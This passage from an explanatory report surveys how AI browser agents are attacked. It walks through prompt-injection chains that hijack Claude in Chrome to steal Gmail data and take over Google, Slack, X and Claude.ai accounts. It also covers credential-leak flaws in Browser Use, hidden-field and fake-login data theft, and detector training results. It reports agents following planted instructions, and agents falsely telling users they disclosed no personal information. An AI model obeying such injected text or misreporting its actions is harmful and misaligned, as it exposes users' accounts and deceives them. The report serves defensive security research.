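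Zenity Labs described a less obvious route in its threat analysis of Claude in Chrome. One of the extension's tools lists a tab's network requests. It omits the headers, which carry cookies, and the message bodies. But it includes the web addresses, where some sites put secrets such as session identifiers or the OAuth tokens that let one service use a person's account at another. Another tool reads what a page's code writes to the browser's developer console, so any secrets that a site's developers print there for debugging are also available to the model.

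An attacker could therefore plant an instruction for Claude to look up a token and send it elsewhere without running a script. Zenity Labs describes this as a risk but doesn't demonstrate it in the analysis.

### Browser Use and the password the model never saw

An automation framework that starts a blank browser has no logged-in sessions to expose, so a developer who wants it to work inside an account has to supply cookies or a password. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) examined how the open-source framework Browser Use protected those passwords. They read its source code and found two serious flaws in version 0.1.44.

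Browser Use included a feature meant to keep passwords from the model. The developer gave each secret a label, such as `x_password`, and the model received only the label. When the model output a command to type `x_password` into a field, the software substituted the real password just before typing. This kept the password out of the text sent to the model's provider, but it didn't limit which websites could receive the password.

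The researchers asked an agent running GPT-4o to read the issues in a GitHub repository. One issue contained a planted instruction that sent the agent to the researchers' site and told it to submit all the labels that stood in for its login details. Browser Use would replace those labels with the real username and password, so the attacker only had to get the model to type the labels into the wrong site.

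A list of approved domains could have blocked the visit to the researchers' site, but the demonstration code didn't set one. Browser Use also extracted host names from addresses incorrectly, so an address could pass as an approved site while the browser went to a different one. Mudryi and colleagues called the list the project's only security mechanism and rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, compared with 8.8 for the password leak.

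The developers fixed the faulty check, CVE-2025-47241, in version 0.1.45. Later versions also let a developer restrict each secret to particular domains, so the software won't fill it in elsewhere. This addresses the leak more directly, although an agent could still type a password into a public comment box on an allowed domain.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers an old version of the tool and an old model. It also doesn't report how often the planted instruction worked. The design problem it exposed still matters, because the model can control where the software sends a secret even when the secret is hidden from the model.

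### From one email to four accounts

In August 2026 Zenity Labs published an attack on Claude in Chrome that began with an email and ended with access to accounts at Google, Slack, X and Claude.ai. It combined session riding with fresh sessions:

1. The researchers send the victim an email that looks like a friendly invitation to coffee but contains hidden instructions.
2. The victim asks Claude to summarise their latest emails, and Claude reads the hostile message along with the rest.
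3. Claude follows the hidden instructions and runs the researchers' script in the logged-in Gmail page.
4. The script requests a list of recent messages and then the text of each one. The browser attaches the victim's Google cookies to every request. The script sends the messages to the researchers' server.
5. Claude gives the victim the summary they asked for.

The researchers then used the same method to make Claude open the victim's Google Drive and run a script that added their account as an editor of every file.

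For the other three accounts, the researchers used the inbox to obtain fresh sessions:

- **Slack.** The researchers' server entered the victim's email address on Slack's sign-in page, using a second copy of Claude in Chrome to fill in the form. Slack emailed the victim a code. The script in the victim's browser found it and sent it to the server, which completed the login.
- **X.** The researchers requested a password reset, and the script collected the confirmation code from Gmail. X gave the researchers a new session token when they finished the reset.
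- **Claude.ai.** The site logs users in with an emailed link. The script took the secret value out of that link, which gave the researchers a session with the victim's earlier chats, uploaded files and connections to other services.

Claude's training and its approval mode should have prevented parts of this attack, but the researchers bypassed both.

The attack worked on Slack, X and Claude.ai because those sites accepted access to the inbox as proof of identity. The emailed code alone would not have opened an account that also required an authenticator app or a security key. The Slack and Claude.ai logins left the victim's own sessions active, so the victim might notice only an unexpected email. A victim is more likely to notice a password reset on X.

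### The Google cookie that a script could read

The Gmail part of the attack didn't need the value of any cookie, because the browser attached the cookies automatically. Sharing the Drive files was harder because Google's sharing service also required an authorisation token, which Google's pages calculate from a cookie called SAPISID.

A token calculated from Google's SAPISID cookie helps against ordinary cross-site request forgery, because a hostile website can't read the cookie and so can't calculate the token. But the code on Google's pages has to read the cookie, so Google can't mark it HttpOnly without changing how those pages work.

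Claude ran the script inside Google's own site. The script read the SAPISID cookie, calculated valid tokens and changed the permissions on all the files in batches. Zenity Labs describes using the cookie in the victim's browser and does not describe sending its value to its own server. The Drive attack was therefore session riding, even though the script had to read a cookie.

The HttpOnly flag would have stopped this particular script from reading the session cookie. But Claude can also click, so a hijacked Claude could have opened Drive's sharing menu and added the attacker there, though this would have been slower and more visible.

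Zenity Labs points out that the attacker keeps access to the files even after the victim changes their password, ends all their sessions and resets two-factor authentication. The victim would have to remove the attacker from the files' sharing settings to end that access.

### How Anthropic handled the reports

Zenity Labs' work was a demonstration, and they report no attacks on the public. They don't give a success rate or name the Claude model they tested. In the mode that requires approval, the victim also had to accept a plan that included Drive.

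On 27 December 2025, Zenity Labs reported that an email could make Claude run scripts. It reported the account takeovers in a second report on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, closed the second report as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January, the first report received the status "informative", which normally means that the information is useful but doesn't require a fix. Anthropic said the same day that the second report was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme.

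Zenity Labs published the research on 5 August and wrote that the vulnerabilities "persist to this day". Three weeks later Anthropic announced that the extension was generally available and said it had improved Claude's training, expanded the probes that look for planted instructions in web content, and added the classifier that checks Claude's actions against the user's request. Any of these changes might interrupt the attack, for instance when Claude reads the hostile email or before it runs the script. Anthropic did not mention Zenity's research or a change to the script tool in the announcement, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

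Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* acknowledges that "the risk is not zero" and suggests using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as banking, healthcare and government. A separate profile has its own cookies, so a hijacked tool finds no sessions there for accounts the user hasn't signed in to from that profile. Zenity's attack is a good reason to keep the main email account out of the profile too, since that account can be used to get into many of the others.

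The extension can also work with the password manager 1Password, which fills in passwords and one-time codes without showing them to Claude. That wouldn't protect a code that a website sends to an inbox Claude is reading.

### What the usual cookie settings can do

Developers designed most cookie defences to stop hostile websites and people who copy cookies. The table shows how four of these defences work against an attacker who controls an AI browser tool.

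| Defence | Cookie theft | Session riding | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| HttpOnly | Stops scripts in the page | No effect | No effect |
| SameSite | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Short lifetime | Limits how long a copied cookie works | Helps only once the session has expired | No effect |
| Device-bound session | Makes a copied cookie useless once it expires | No effect | No effect |

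**HttpOnly** protects only the cookie's value. The script in Zenity's attack read the whole inbox without seeing an HttpOnly cookie.

The SameSite cookie attribute does little against a hijacked tool because the tool can open the target site directly, as a person would by typing its address. The browser then sends even Strict cookies. Once the tool is on the site, its clicks and form submissions within that site count as same-site requests. SameSite still helps against attacks on framed pages.

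A stolen cookie is less valuable if it expires soon. Balliauw (2026), in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*, notes that a copied cookie works until it expires, which can take weeks on a site with long sessions. If cookies lasted only a few minutes, users would have to keep logging in all day, and they would still be exposed during the task itself because people use these tools while logged in.

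### Binding a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) let a site use short-lived cookies without asking the user to log in again. The browser renews each cookie automatically, but must first prove that it is still on the original device.

An ordinary session cookie carries no proof that it is being used on the device that logged in, so someone who copies it can skip the whole login, including any second factor or passkey, as security researcher Scott Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*.

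W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) sets out the draft standard. It works roughly as follows:

1. After the user logs in, the server invites the browser to register a device-bound session.
2. The browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It sends the public key to the server and keeps the private key on the device.
3. The server issues a short-lived cookie, and the browser uses it like any other.
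4. When a request needs the cookie but it has expired, the browser holds the request back and contacts the server's refresh address.
5. The browser signs a challenge from the server with the private key.
6. The server checks the signature against the public key and issues a new cookie. The browser then sends the original request.

Chrome keeps the private key in security hardware (the Trusted Platform Module on Windows, the Secure Enclave on a Mac). Software can ask the hardware to sign something but can't copy the key out. An attacker who copies a ten-minute cookie to another machine can use it for at most ten minutes, because that machine can't sign the next challenge.

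Ackerman and colleagues say that each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to recognise a device across sites. They also report that Google saw a significant reduction in session theft where it used an early version, but they give no figure.

### Where device binding is in use

Google made DBSC publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026. By 28 May it was on by default for personal and organisational Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Administrators can't turn it off.

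The feature is reaching Macs more slowly. Google began a gradual release on macOS with Chrome 147, and in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that Chrome had put his Mac in a comparison group without the feature.

Each website also has to support the system on its servers. Report URI, the security monitoring company that Helme runs, may be one of the first outside Google to support it for all users. It started with 1% of logins on 25 July 2026 and reached 100% on 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were device-bound (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Most of its users are developers and security professionals, so the share may be lower on other sites.

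The web hosting company Vercel was introducing device-bound sessions in November (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). Microsoft's .NET 11 includes an experimental version for developers, which could make adoption easier.

A browser that doesn't support DBSC ignores the server's request to bind the session and continues with an ordinary cookie. A site can therefore introduce DBSC without locking anyone out, but users of those browsers don't get the protection. Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describes two faults that also turned a bound session back into an ordinary one while everything seemed to work. A site that offers binding therefore needs to check that it is enforcing it.

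### Why a hijacked tool can still use the session

Device binding lets a server check where a request comes from. When an attacker hijacks an AI browser tool, the requests still come from the right device and browser, so the server has no sign that anything is wrong. If the cookie expires during the attack, the browser signs the challenge and gets a new cookie, as it would for the user.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) won't prevent temporary access to a session while an attacker is present on the device, because any program running as the user can probably still ask for signatures. W3C lists this limit among the standard's "non-goals" with malware in mind, but it applies even more clearly to a browser tool, which doesn't need to ask for a signature.

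Google accounts already had device binding by default in Chrome on Windows when Zenity Labs published its attack. Device binding would not have stopped the script from reading Gmail or sharing the Drive files, because both happened in the victim's browser.

W3C expects some benefit from forcing attackers to work on the victim's device, where security software is more likely to notice them. This may help less with AI tools, because an attacker who hijacks an assistant doesn't need to run malware on the computer. The attacker can use a program that the user installed and asked to read their email.

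Device binding doesn't stop an attacker from starting a new session either. If an attacker logs in to Slack with a stolen code, the attacker's browser creates its own key. A site that supports DBSC would then bind the new session to the attacker's machine.

Single sign-on, which lets people log in to many sites through an account they already have, such as Google, creates a related problem. The provider usually doesn't ask for the password again if the user is already signed in. W3C warns that malware with brief access to a computer could use this to open a session at another site, bind it to the malware's own key and steal both. The draft standard lets the second site require the same hardware key as the original login, so the new session would not work on another computer.

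A hijacked browser tool could still click the sign-in button, sign in with the correct key, and use the new session immediately. The attacker could then reach an account that the user hadn't opened that day.

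## How can the tool leak passwords and other form data?

Logging out ends a session, but an attacker who gets a password or card number can keep using it until its owner notices and replaces it. The owner can't replace a date of birth or a medical history.

An AI browser tool can leak passwords and other form data in two main ways. A page may trick the tool into filling in more than the task needs, or the tool may read something on one site, keep it in its history and later write it on another site.

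### What a form holds

| Data | Where it is | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text typed but not yet sent | In the field, as part of the DOM | Scripts in the page; tools that read field values |
| Masked password | In the field, as plain text behind the dots | Scripts in the page; some tools |
| Hidden field, such as an anti-forgery token | In the page's HTML | Scripts in the page; tools that read raw HTML or run scripts |
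| Autofilled details | In the form, once the browser has filled it | Scripts in the page; tools that read field values |
| Details the user gave the tool for a task | In the conversation | The model, which can type them into any form |
| Data the tool read on another site | In the conversation | The model, which can type them into any form |

The dots in a password field hide the password only on screen. The browser keeps it in the DOM as ordinary text, so a script can read it even though a screenshot doesn't show it. In the University of Washington tests, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could both read masked passwords.

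An anti-forgery token is a random value that a server puts in a hidden field and checks when the user submits the form. It protects against cross-site request forgery because a hostile site can't normally read it. If a tool passed the token to an attacker, the attacker could build a request that passes the check, although the request would still need the victim's cookies.

The last two rows are specific to AI tools. A user booking a flight may give the tool a passport number and card details at the start. From then on, the model controls which fields they go into.

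### Password managers and autofill

Automatic form filling is risky even without AI. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that autofill could expose a password without any action by the user, and that browsers could put personal details into fields the user couldn't see.

A password manager gives some protection against fake sites because it normally offers a password only on the site where the user saved it. That protection disappears if the user types the password into the chat, or if the tool can fetch passwords from the manager as text, because the model then controls where the password goes.

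1Password has published a benchmark for agents that can open emails, follow links, retrieve stored passwords and fill in login forms. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, some models recognise phishing sites almost perfectly when asked, but can still carry out the scam when working as agents.

Hiding the password from the model helps only if the software also checks the site, as the flaw in Browser Use showed.

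### Filling in more than the task needs

*AgentDAM*, a benchmark for web agents, tests data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only if a task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were all prone to using sensitive information they didn't need. An attacker can exploit this by giving the agent somewhere to enter that information.

Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, tested an early attack of this kind, the Environmental Injection Attack. It assumes that the attacker can change a website's code, for example because the site's developers have unknowingly used a software library that someone tampered with. The main version works like this:

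1. The attacker's code adds an invisible copy of a real field, such as the one for the recipient's name, with a hidden label that directs the agent to it.
2. The agent looks at a screenshot, which seems normal, and decides to type the name.
3. The agent searches the HTML for the matching field and picks the copy.
4. The attacker's code sends the name to another site and deletes the copy. The agent carries on with the task, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

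The researchers tried this on SeeAct, a research agent, using three models and 177 steps from tasks on saved versions of real websites. The attack had its highest success rate, 70%, with GPT-4V and the copy placed just above the real field. For the same model and type of attack, the success rate averaged 38% over eight positions and was 4% with the copy at the bottom of the page.

The researchers also tried to obtain the user's whole request, which might contain travel dates and a destination as well as an email address. The attack never worked with invisible text, because SeeAct used only the screenshot to decide what to type. When they made the text faintly visible, the attack succeeded in up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V and never with the other two models.

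The 16% success rate for stealing the user's request to the agent arguably matters more than the 70% rate for stealing details such as a name. Someone who controls a site's code can already read whatever a visitor types into its real fields, so stealing a name this way gains the attacker little. Liao and colleagues point out that an ordinary malicious script can't obtain the request, because nobody types it into the page.

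Warning the agent about prompt injection made almost no difference. Liao and colleagues suggest that the planted labels looked like normal guidance and that the model lacked a clear standard for what a normal website should contain. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages.

### Tests on newer models

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted pages from that study for newer models. They tested seven models in six versions of open-source agents, as well as two commercial products. The table shows how often the prompt injections succeeded, excluding cases where the agent couldn't have performed the action even if the user had asked for it.

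| Model or product | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, average over the open-source agents | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, average over the open-source agents | 36.0% |
| Claude Computer Use, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini Computer Use, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.3% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 70%, because they combine three kinds of harm: entering private data such as a card number, downloading a suspicious file and granting a permission such as camera access. They do show that models newer than GPT-4V were also vulnerable. The software around the model also made a large difference. With the same seven models, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time in SeeAct and 8% in Skyvern 1.0, another open-source agent.

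Some test pages gave the agent an opportunity to do something unsafe without a planted instruction to do it. SeeAct acted unsafely on 50% of these pages, about the same as on pages with an instruction. In one example, a form for choosing university courses included a field for a credit card number. An agent may fill it in because it treats every field as part of the task.

Wu and colleagues think that explicit attack text sometimes helps the model recognize an attack. If so, a filter that looks for hostile instructions will miss threats such as an unnecessary card field, which contains none.

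### A login that the task doesn't need

Guo and colleagues used a fake login step to give agents a reason to hand over data. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, suggesting that the visitor had to log in to continue. The pop-up led to a form that asked for personal details, and the researchers had given the agents made-up details as background information. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information on the page.

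Across 1,175 tasks with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the agents opened the fake login page 93% of the time on average and entered the details 86% of the time. The attacker didn't need to know what the user had asked for. The test doesn't cover the newest models, and it began with the agent already on the copied page, whereas a real attacker would have to get it there.

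The agents had the details in their instructions, so a password manager could not have stopped the leak. A user can reduce this risk by giving the tool only the details needed for the current task.

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (2026) describes agents that noticed deception but didn't act on it. The researchers gave four agents a wallet, a US Social Security number and a password, then sent them to 91 scam sites built for the test. The attacks were highly effective at extracting personal information.

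However, high rates on purpose-built pages may exaggerate the danger from typical scams. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested six models on 363 reconstructions of reported scam sites, and 186 of the sites deceived none of the models. Only 13 deceived all six, and the hardest fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the deceptions. Presumably, most of the scammers hadn't designed their sites to deceive AI agents, and those who do could copy whatever works.

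### Carrying data from one site to another

The best evidence on data moving between sites comes from SOPBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026. In the benchmark, the user first asks the tool to do something on a private site, such as checking a prescription, and then to do an unrelated task on another site, such as replying to a comment. The second site contains planted instructions to include the private data in what the tool writes there.

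The benchmark has ten kinds of private site: shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment portals, document stores, health insurers and pharmacies. Their data includes payment details, account balances, travel documents, job offers and medication histories. The destinations imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, so there are 50 combinations of site and destination.

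Wang and colleagues tested five browsers or agents. They ran three open-source ones (BrowserOS, SeeAct and VisualWebArena) 100 times per combination with each model. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination only three times per model. They counted a run as a leak only if the tool wrote exactly the data specified in the planted text, so partial leaks, such as a card number with one digit missing, did not count.

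An attacker has more control over a Google Form, which anyone can create and fill with their own questions, than over a Reddit page, where they can only add a post or comment. With GPT-5.4 and attack text written by hand, BrowserOS leaked data in 81% to 100% of runs on Google Forms, depending on the private site, and in 3% to 42% on Reddit.

An attacker who owns a form has an advantage because the user asked the tool to fill it in, and the answers go to the form's owner. An insurance number would look much more out of place in a Reddit reply to a stranger, and everyone could see it there.

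The difference between destinations wasn't consistent across agents, though. VisualWebArena with the same model leaked shopping data in 90% of runs on Reddit and 63% on Google Forms. An attacker can also improve the text by having another model revise it repeatedly. When Wang and colleagues did this, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 31% to 73% of runs on Reddit.

The next table gives results for Comet and Atlas on three of the destinations. Each figure is out of 30, from three runs on each of the ten kinds of private site.

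| Browser and model | Google Forms | X | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| Comet, GPT-5.4 | 29 | 21 | 15 |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 17 | 14 |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 11 | 16 |

These totals show that the attack works on commercial browsers and that Google Forms is the easiest of the three destinations, but they don't support finer comparisons. Two leaks in three runs, a common result for a single combination, is consistent with a true leak rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

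### How far the synthetic pages generalise

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 generate most of the pages, to avoid using real people's data or posting to live sites. They also tested BrowserOS on a small set of saved real pages, with email, insurance and airline sites as the sources. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 61% of runs on X and at least 97% on Google Forms. On the generated pages, the rates were 27% to 55% on X and 100% on Google Forms, so using generated pages doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

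The scenario helps the attacker more than the pages do. Each planted instruction asks for the data that the tool has just handled. Someone leaving a comment on Reddit wouldn't know whether the next reader's tool had just visited a pharmacy's site or a bank's, so they would have to ask for something more general. Every run also includes a visit to a private site followed by a visit to a page with planted text, so the rates describe what happens under those conditions and don't measure how often they occur in ordinary browsing.

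Comet and Atlas were tested only on synthetic pages. Even the saved copies of real pages lacked any checks a live site might run when someone posts a comment.

### BioShocking

In SOPBench, the private data is already in the tool's history. A hostile page can also make the tool fetch private data, as LayerX showed with its BioShocking attack, published in June 2026. The user asks the tool to solve a puzzle on a web page, and one step of the puzzle sends the tool to a site where the user is logged in. The attack got past the safety training of all six tools LayerX tested.

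In the test, the page redirected each tool to the victim's work repository on GitHub. The tool copied SSH credentials, which give access to another computer, from a plain text file there and passed them to the attacker. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that none of the six tools flagged this as a violation of its rules.

| Tool | Reported | Outcome, according to LayerX |
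|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

LayerX's demonstration took credentials from a harmless file set up for the test, and didn't open a password manager or read the browser's cookies. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) makes the attack sound broader by giving saved passwords and session cookies as examples of the stolen data. A tool that can read one private page can usually read others, so the same method could expose any password that someone has left in a document or email. LayerX gives no success rate, and the user has to ask the tool to play the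 game.

### Leaks without an attacker

Data can also cross between sites without a planted instruction. Wang and colleagues tested their example of a page summary that picks up a private frame, and BrowserOS included data from the frame in every run with all three models.

The user had asked for a summary of everything on the page, which makes the 100% rate less surprising. The failure is that nothing warned the user or the model that the text came from two sites. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the tool visited the two sites in turn with no planted text.

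That last result covers only what the tool wrote. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool can also reveal private information through the options it chooses. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to look up their role in a trade union and then register them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. An agent that picks the union reveals to the website that the user is probably a member. Agents that had read the membership record picked the union in 90.3% of sessions.

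In each of 20 scenarios, an agent could complete its task equally well by choosing a general option or a more specific one that revealed a private fact. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, but six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, chose the revealing option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. All six ran in Browser Use. Agents that hadn't read any private information chose the general option 87.2% of the time, so a preference for specific options doesn't fully explain the leaks.

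How often agents revealed information depended heavily on its type. They often revealed a user's occupation or subscription level but seldom the user's bank or health provider. Agents may have chosen some pages to be helpful, since a page for clinicians could be more useful to a clinician than a general one. That doesn't explain why they still revealed information in 56.7% of the sessions in which they had written themselves a note to keep it private.

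Shahriar and colleagues used simple synthetic sites, and their agents kept the full history of each session. Agents that discard more of what they read might leak less. Like *AgentTell*, *SPILLage* (2026) found that actions reveal more than text, but it tested agents on live shopping sites. In 1,080 runs with two agent frameworks and three models, agents overshared about five times as often through their actions as through what they typed. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* explains that searches, clicks and page visits are visible to the site and to any analytics service it uses.

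Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about these leaks. In 34.5% of the sessions where an agent in the *AgentTell* study revealed the private fact, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

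## How well do trained models and detectors resist?

Many of the attacks described so far work only if the model treats a page's text as an instruction. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to ignore instructions in page content and by running a separate detector that looks for planted text. Both lower the share of attacks that succeed, but neither is guaranteed to stop every attack.

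### Training the model

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results as it practises a task. Claude practises on simulated web content with planted instructions, and earns the reward when it recognises a malicious instruction and refuses to follow it, even if the text sounds official or urgent.

A model trained this way learns from the attacks its trainers already know, so developers keep looking for new ones. Anthropic employs red teamers, people who attack a system in order to improve it, and wrote in November 2025 that they consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search:

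1. A language model plays the attacker and writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs Atlas's agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker better with practice.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, and the search starts again.

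In one attack found this way, an email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. By late December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained against attacks found in this search.

OpenAI's own attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. OpenAI hopes this will let it find attacks before outsiders do, but Zenity Labs' WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on Atlas the following month showed that it doesn't always.

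### Adding a detector

A detector can check incoming text or outgoing actions. Anthropic does both in Claude in Chrome, and if either check finds a risk, the extension blocks the action or waits for the user's approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls the checks on incoming text "probes" and the combination "auto mode". An attack has to get past both checks, but they may not fail independently, because intent collision, for example, could mislead both.

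The easiest way to build a detector is to ask a general-purpose model whether a page contains an injection, but doing this for every page is expensive. The alternative is to train a small model for this one job. This is difficult because ordinary pages are full of harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text. And if the hostile and harmless training pages come from different sources, the detector may learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognising injections.

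Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, addressed this by giving each hostile page a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection. The researchers work at Perplexity and at Purdue and Rutgers universities. They used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of one small detector for text and another for screenshots. Training minimises this quantity:

```
½ [BCE(f(attacked), 1) + BCE(f(clean), 0)]
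  + λ · softplus(m − f(attacked) + f(clean))
```

`f` is the detector's score for a page. The first line trains the detector to label each page correctly, individually, using binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. The second line compares the two pages, with a penalty that is large when the attacked page fails to outscore the clean one by a margin `m` and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. The constant `λ` sets how much the comparison counts. Both pages have the same topic and layout, so the detector can't use either to widen the gap.

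### The developers' results

Anthropic has published results for browser use since the extension's pilot in August 2025. The pilot's success rates below come from eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, and the number of cases comes from *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*.

| Date and model | Test | Safeguards tested | Success without them | Success with them |
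|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025, Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Site permissions, confirmations, blocked sites | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Nov 2025, Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Improved detectors | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Sept 2026, Fable 5 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Auto mode | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Sept 2026, Fable 5.1 | Same | Auto mode | 2.64% | 0% |
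| Sept 2026, Opus 5 | Same | Auto mode | 2.09% | 0% |
| Sept 2026, Sonnet 5 | Same | Auto mode | 0.28% | 0% |

The test changed each time, so the table doesn't measure a steady trend. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In November 2025, the older safeguards reduced Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it down to 1.4%. The rates for three other Claude models fell from between 12% and 14% to about 2%. The better detectors therefore made more difference than the newer model.

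In the September 2026 test, Anthropic ran the newer models in Claude Cowork and replayed attacks that had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. A result of zero in 110 environments is good, but even if those environments were a random sample of such attacks, up to about 2.7% of similar environments could be vulnerable. The figures without safeguards describe a setting customers can't choose, since Cowork always runs the probes.

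A different safety feature caused most of Fable 5.1's failures. When a classifier for cybersecurity or biology blocks Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model, here Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in 11% of attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly one in six of the attempts Opus 4.8 handled succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attempts that triggered the classifier may have contained stronger attacks, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models. Anthropic checked all 29 successes and rated the scenarios low in severity.

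Anthropic's help page gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with the current safeguards, in an internal test that combines known techniques. That figure depends on the safeguards and the choice of attacks as well as the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even the September results describe the previous version.

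OpenAI's results are harder to apply to browsers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer. The rate was higher for attacks that arrived through tools or outside content, as they do with browser tools. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

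The best comparison for Google comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming competitions. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and desktop control, but not web browsers specifically. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models and measured how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic reports a rate of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate for another developer's model. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate was higher, at 4.1%, on desktop control, the part most like browser use.

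### Injections collected from live pages

BrowseSafe++ provides evidence about detectors from real browsing, rather than mainly from attacks written for a test. Chen and colleagues began with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. An existing classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. They added a daily sample of pages containing suspicious phrases and had almost 1.1 million pages after removing duplicates.

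GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each judged every page twice, and a page needed four of the six votes to count as containing an injection. Only 5.3% of the pages passed. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude rewrite the sensitive parts of each page but left the injection unchanged. After further checks they had 32,187 pairs of pages from live sites, and they added 6,488 pairs from their earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. Security researchers testing the browser, rather than criminals, may have planted some of the live injections.

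The injections from live sites are dated, so they show how attacks changed over time. The researchers sorted them by technique, position on the page and goal, and had found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Attempts to give the model a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Training a detector only on the 2025 examples would have left out the 133 combinations first seen in 2026.

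The collection covers dozens of languages, but about 89% of the injections are at least partly in English. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. The researchers classed the wording of 96% of injections as explicit and about 1% as stealthy, so the benchmark gives little evidence about attacks that blend into the user's task.

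Every page comes as HTML, Markdown (which resembles extracted text), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The researchers checked that the injection appeared in all four views and moved it if it was missing from any of them. The results therefore show how well a detector recognises an injection in each view, but not how often converting a page to that view drops the injection.

### Misses and false alarms

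The researchers tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 general models on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an injection. They prompted the general models to classify each page. The table shows selected results, rounded to whole percentages. The share of missed injections is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Missed, HTML | False alarms, HTML | Missed, accessibility tree | False alarms, accessibility tree |
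|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21% | 3% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 23% | 2% | 18% |
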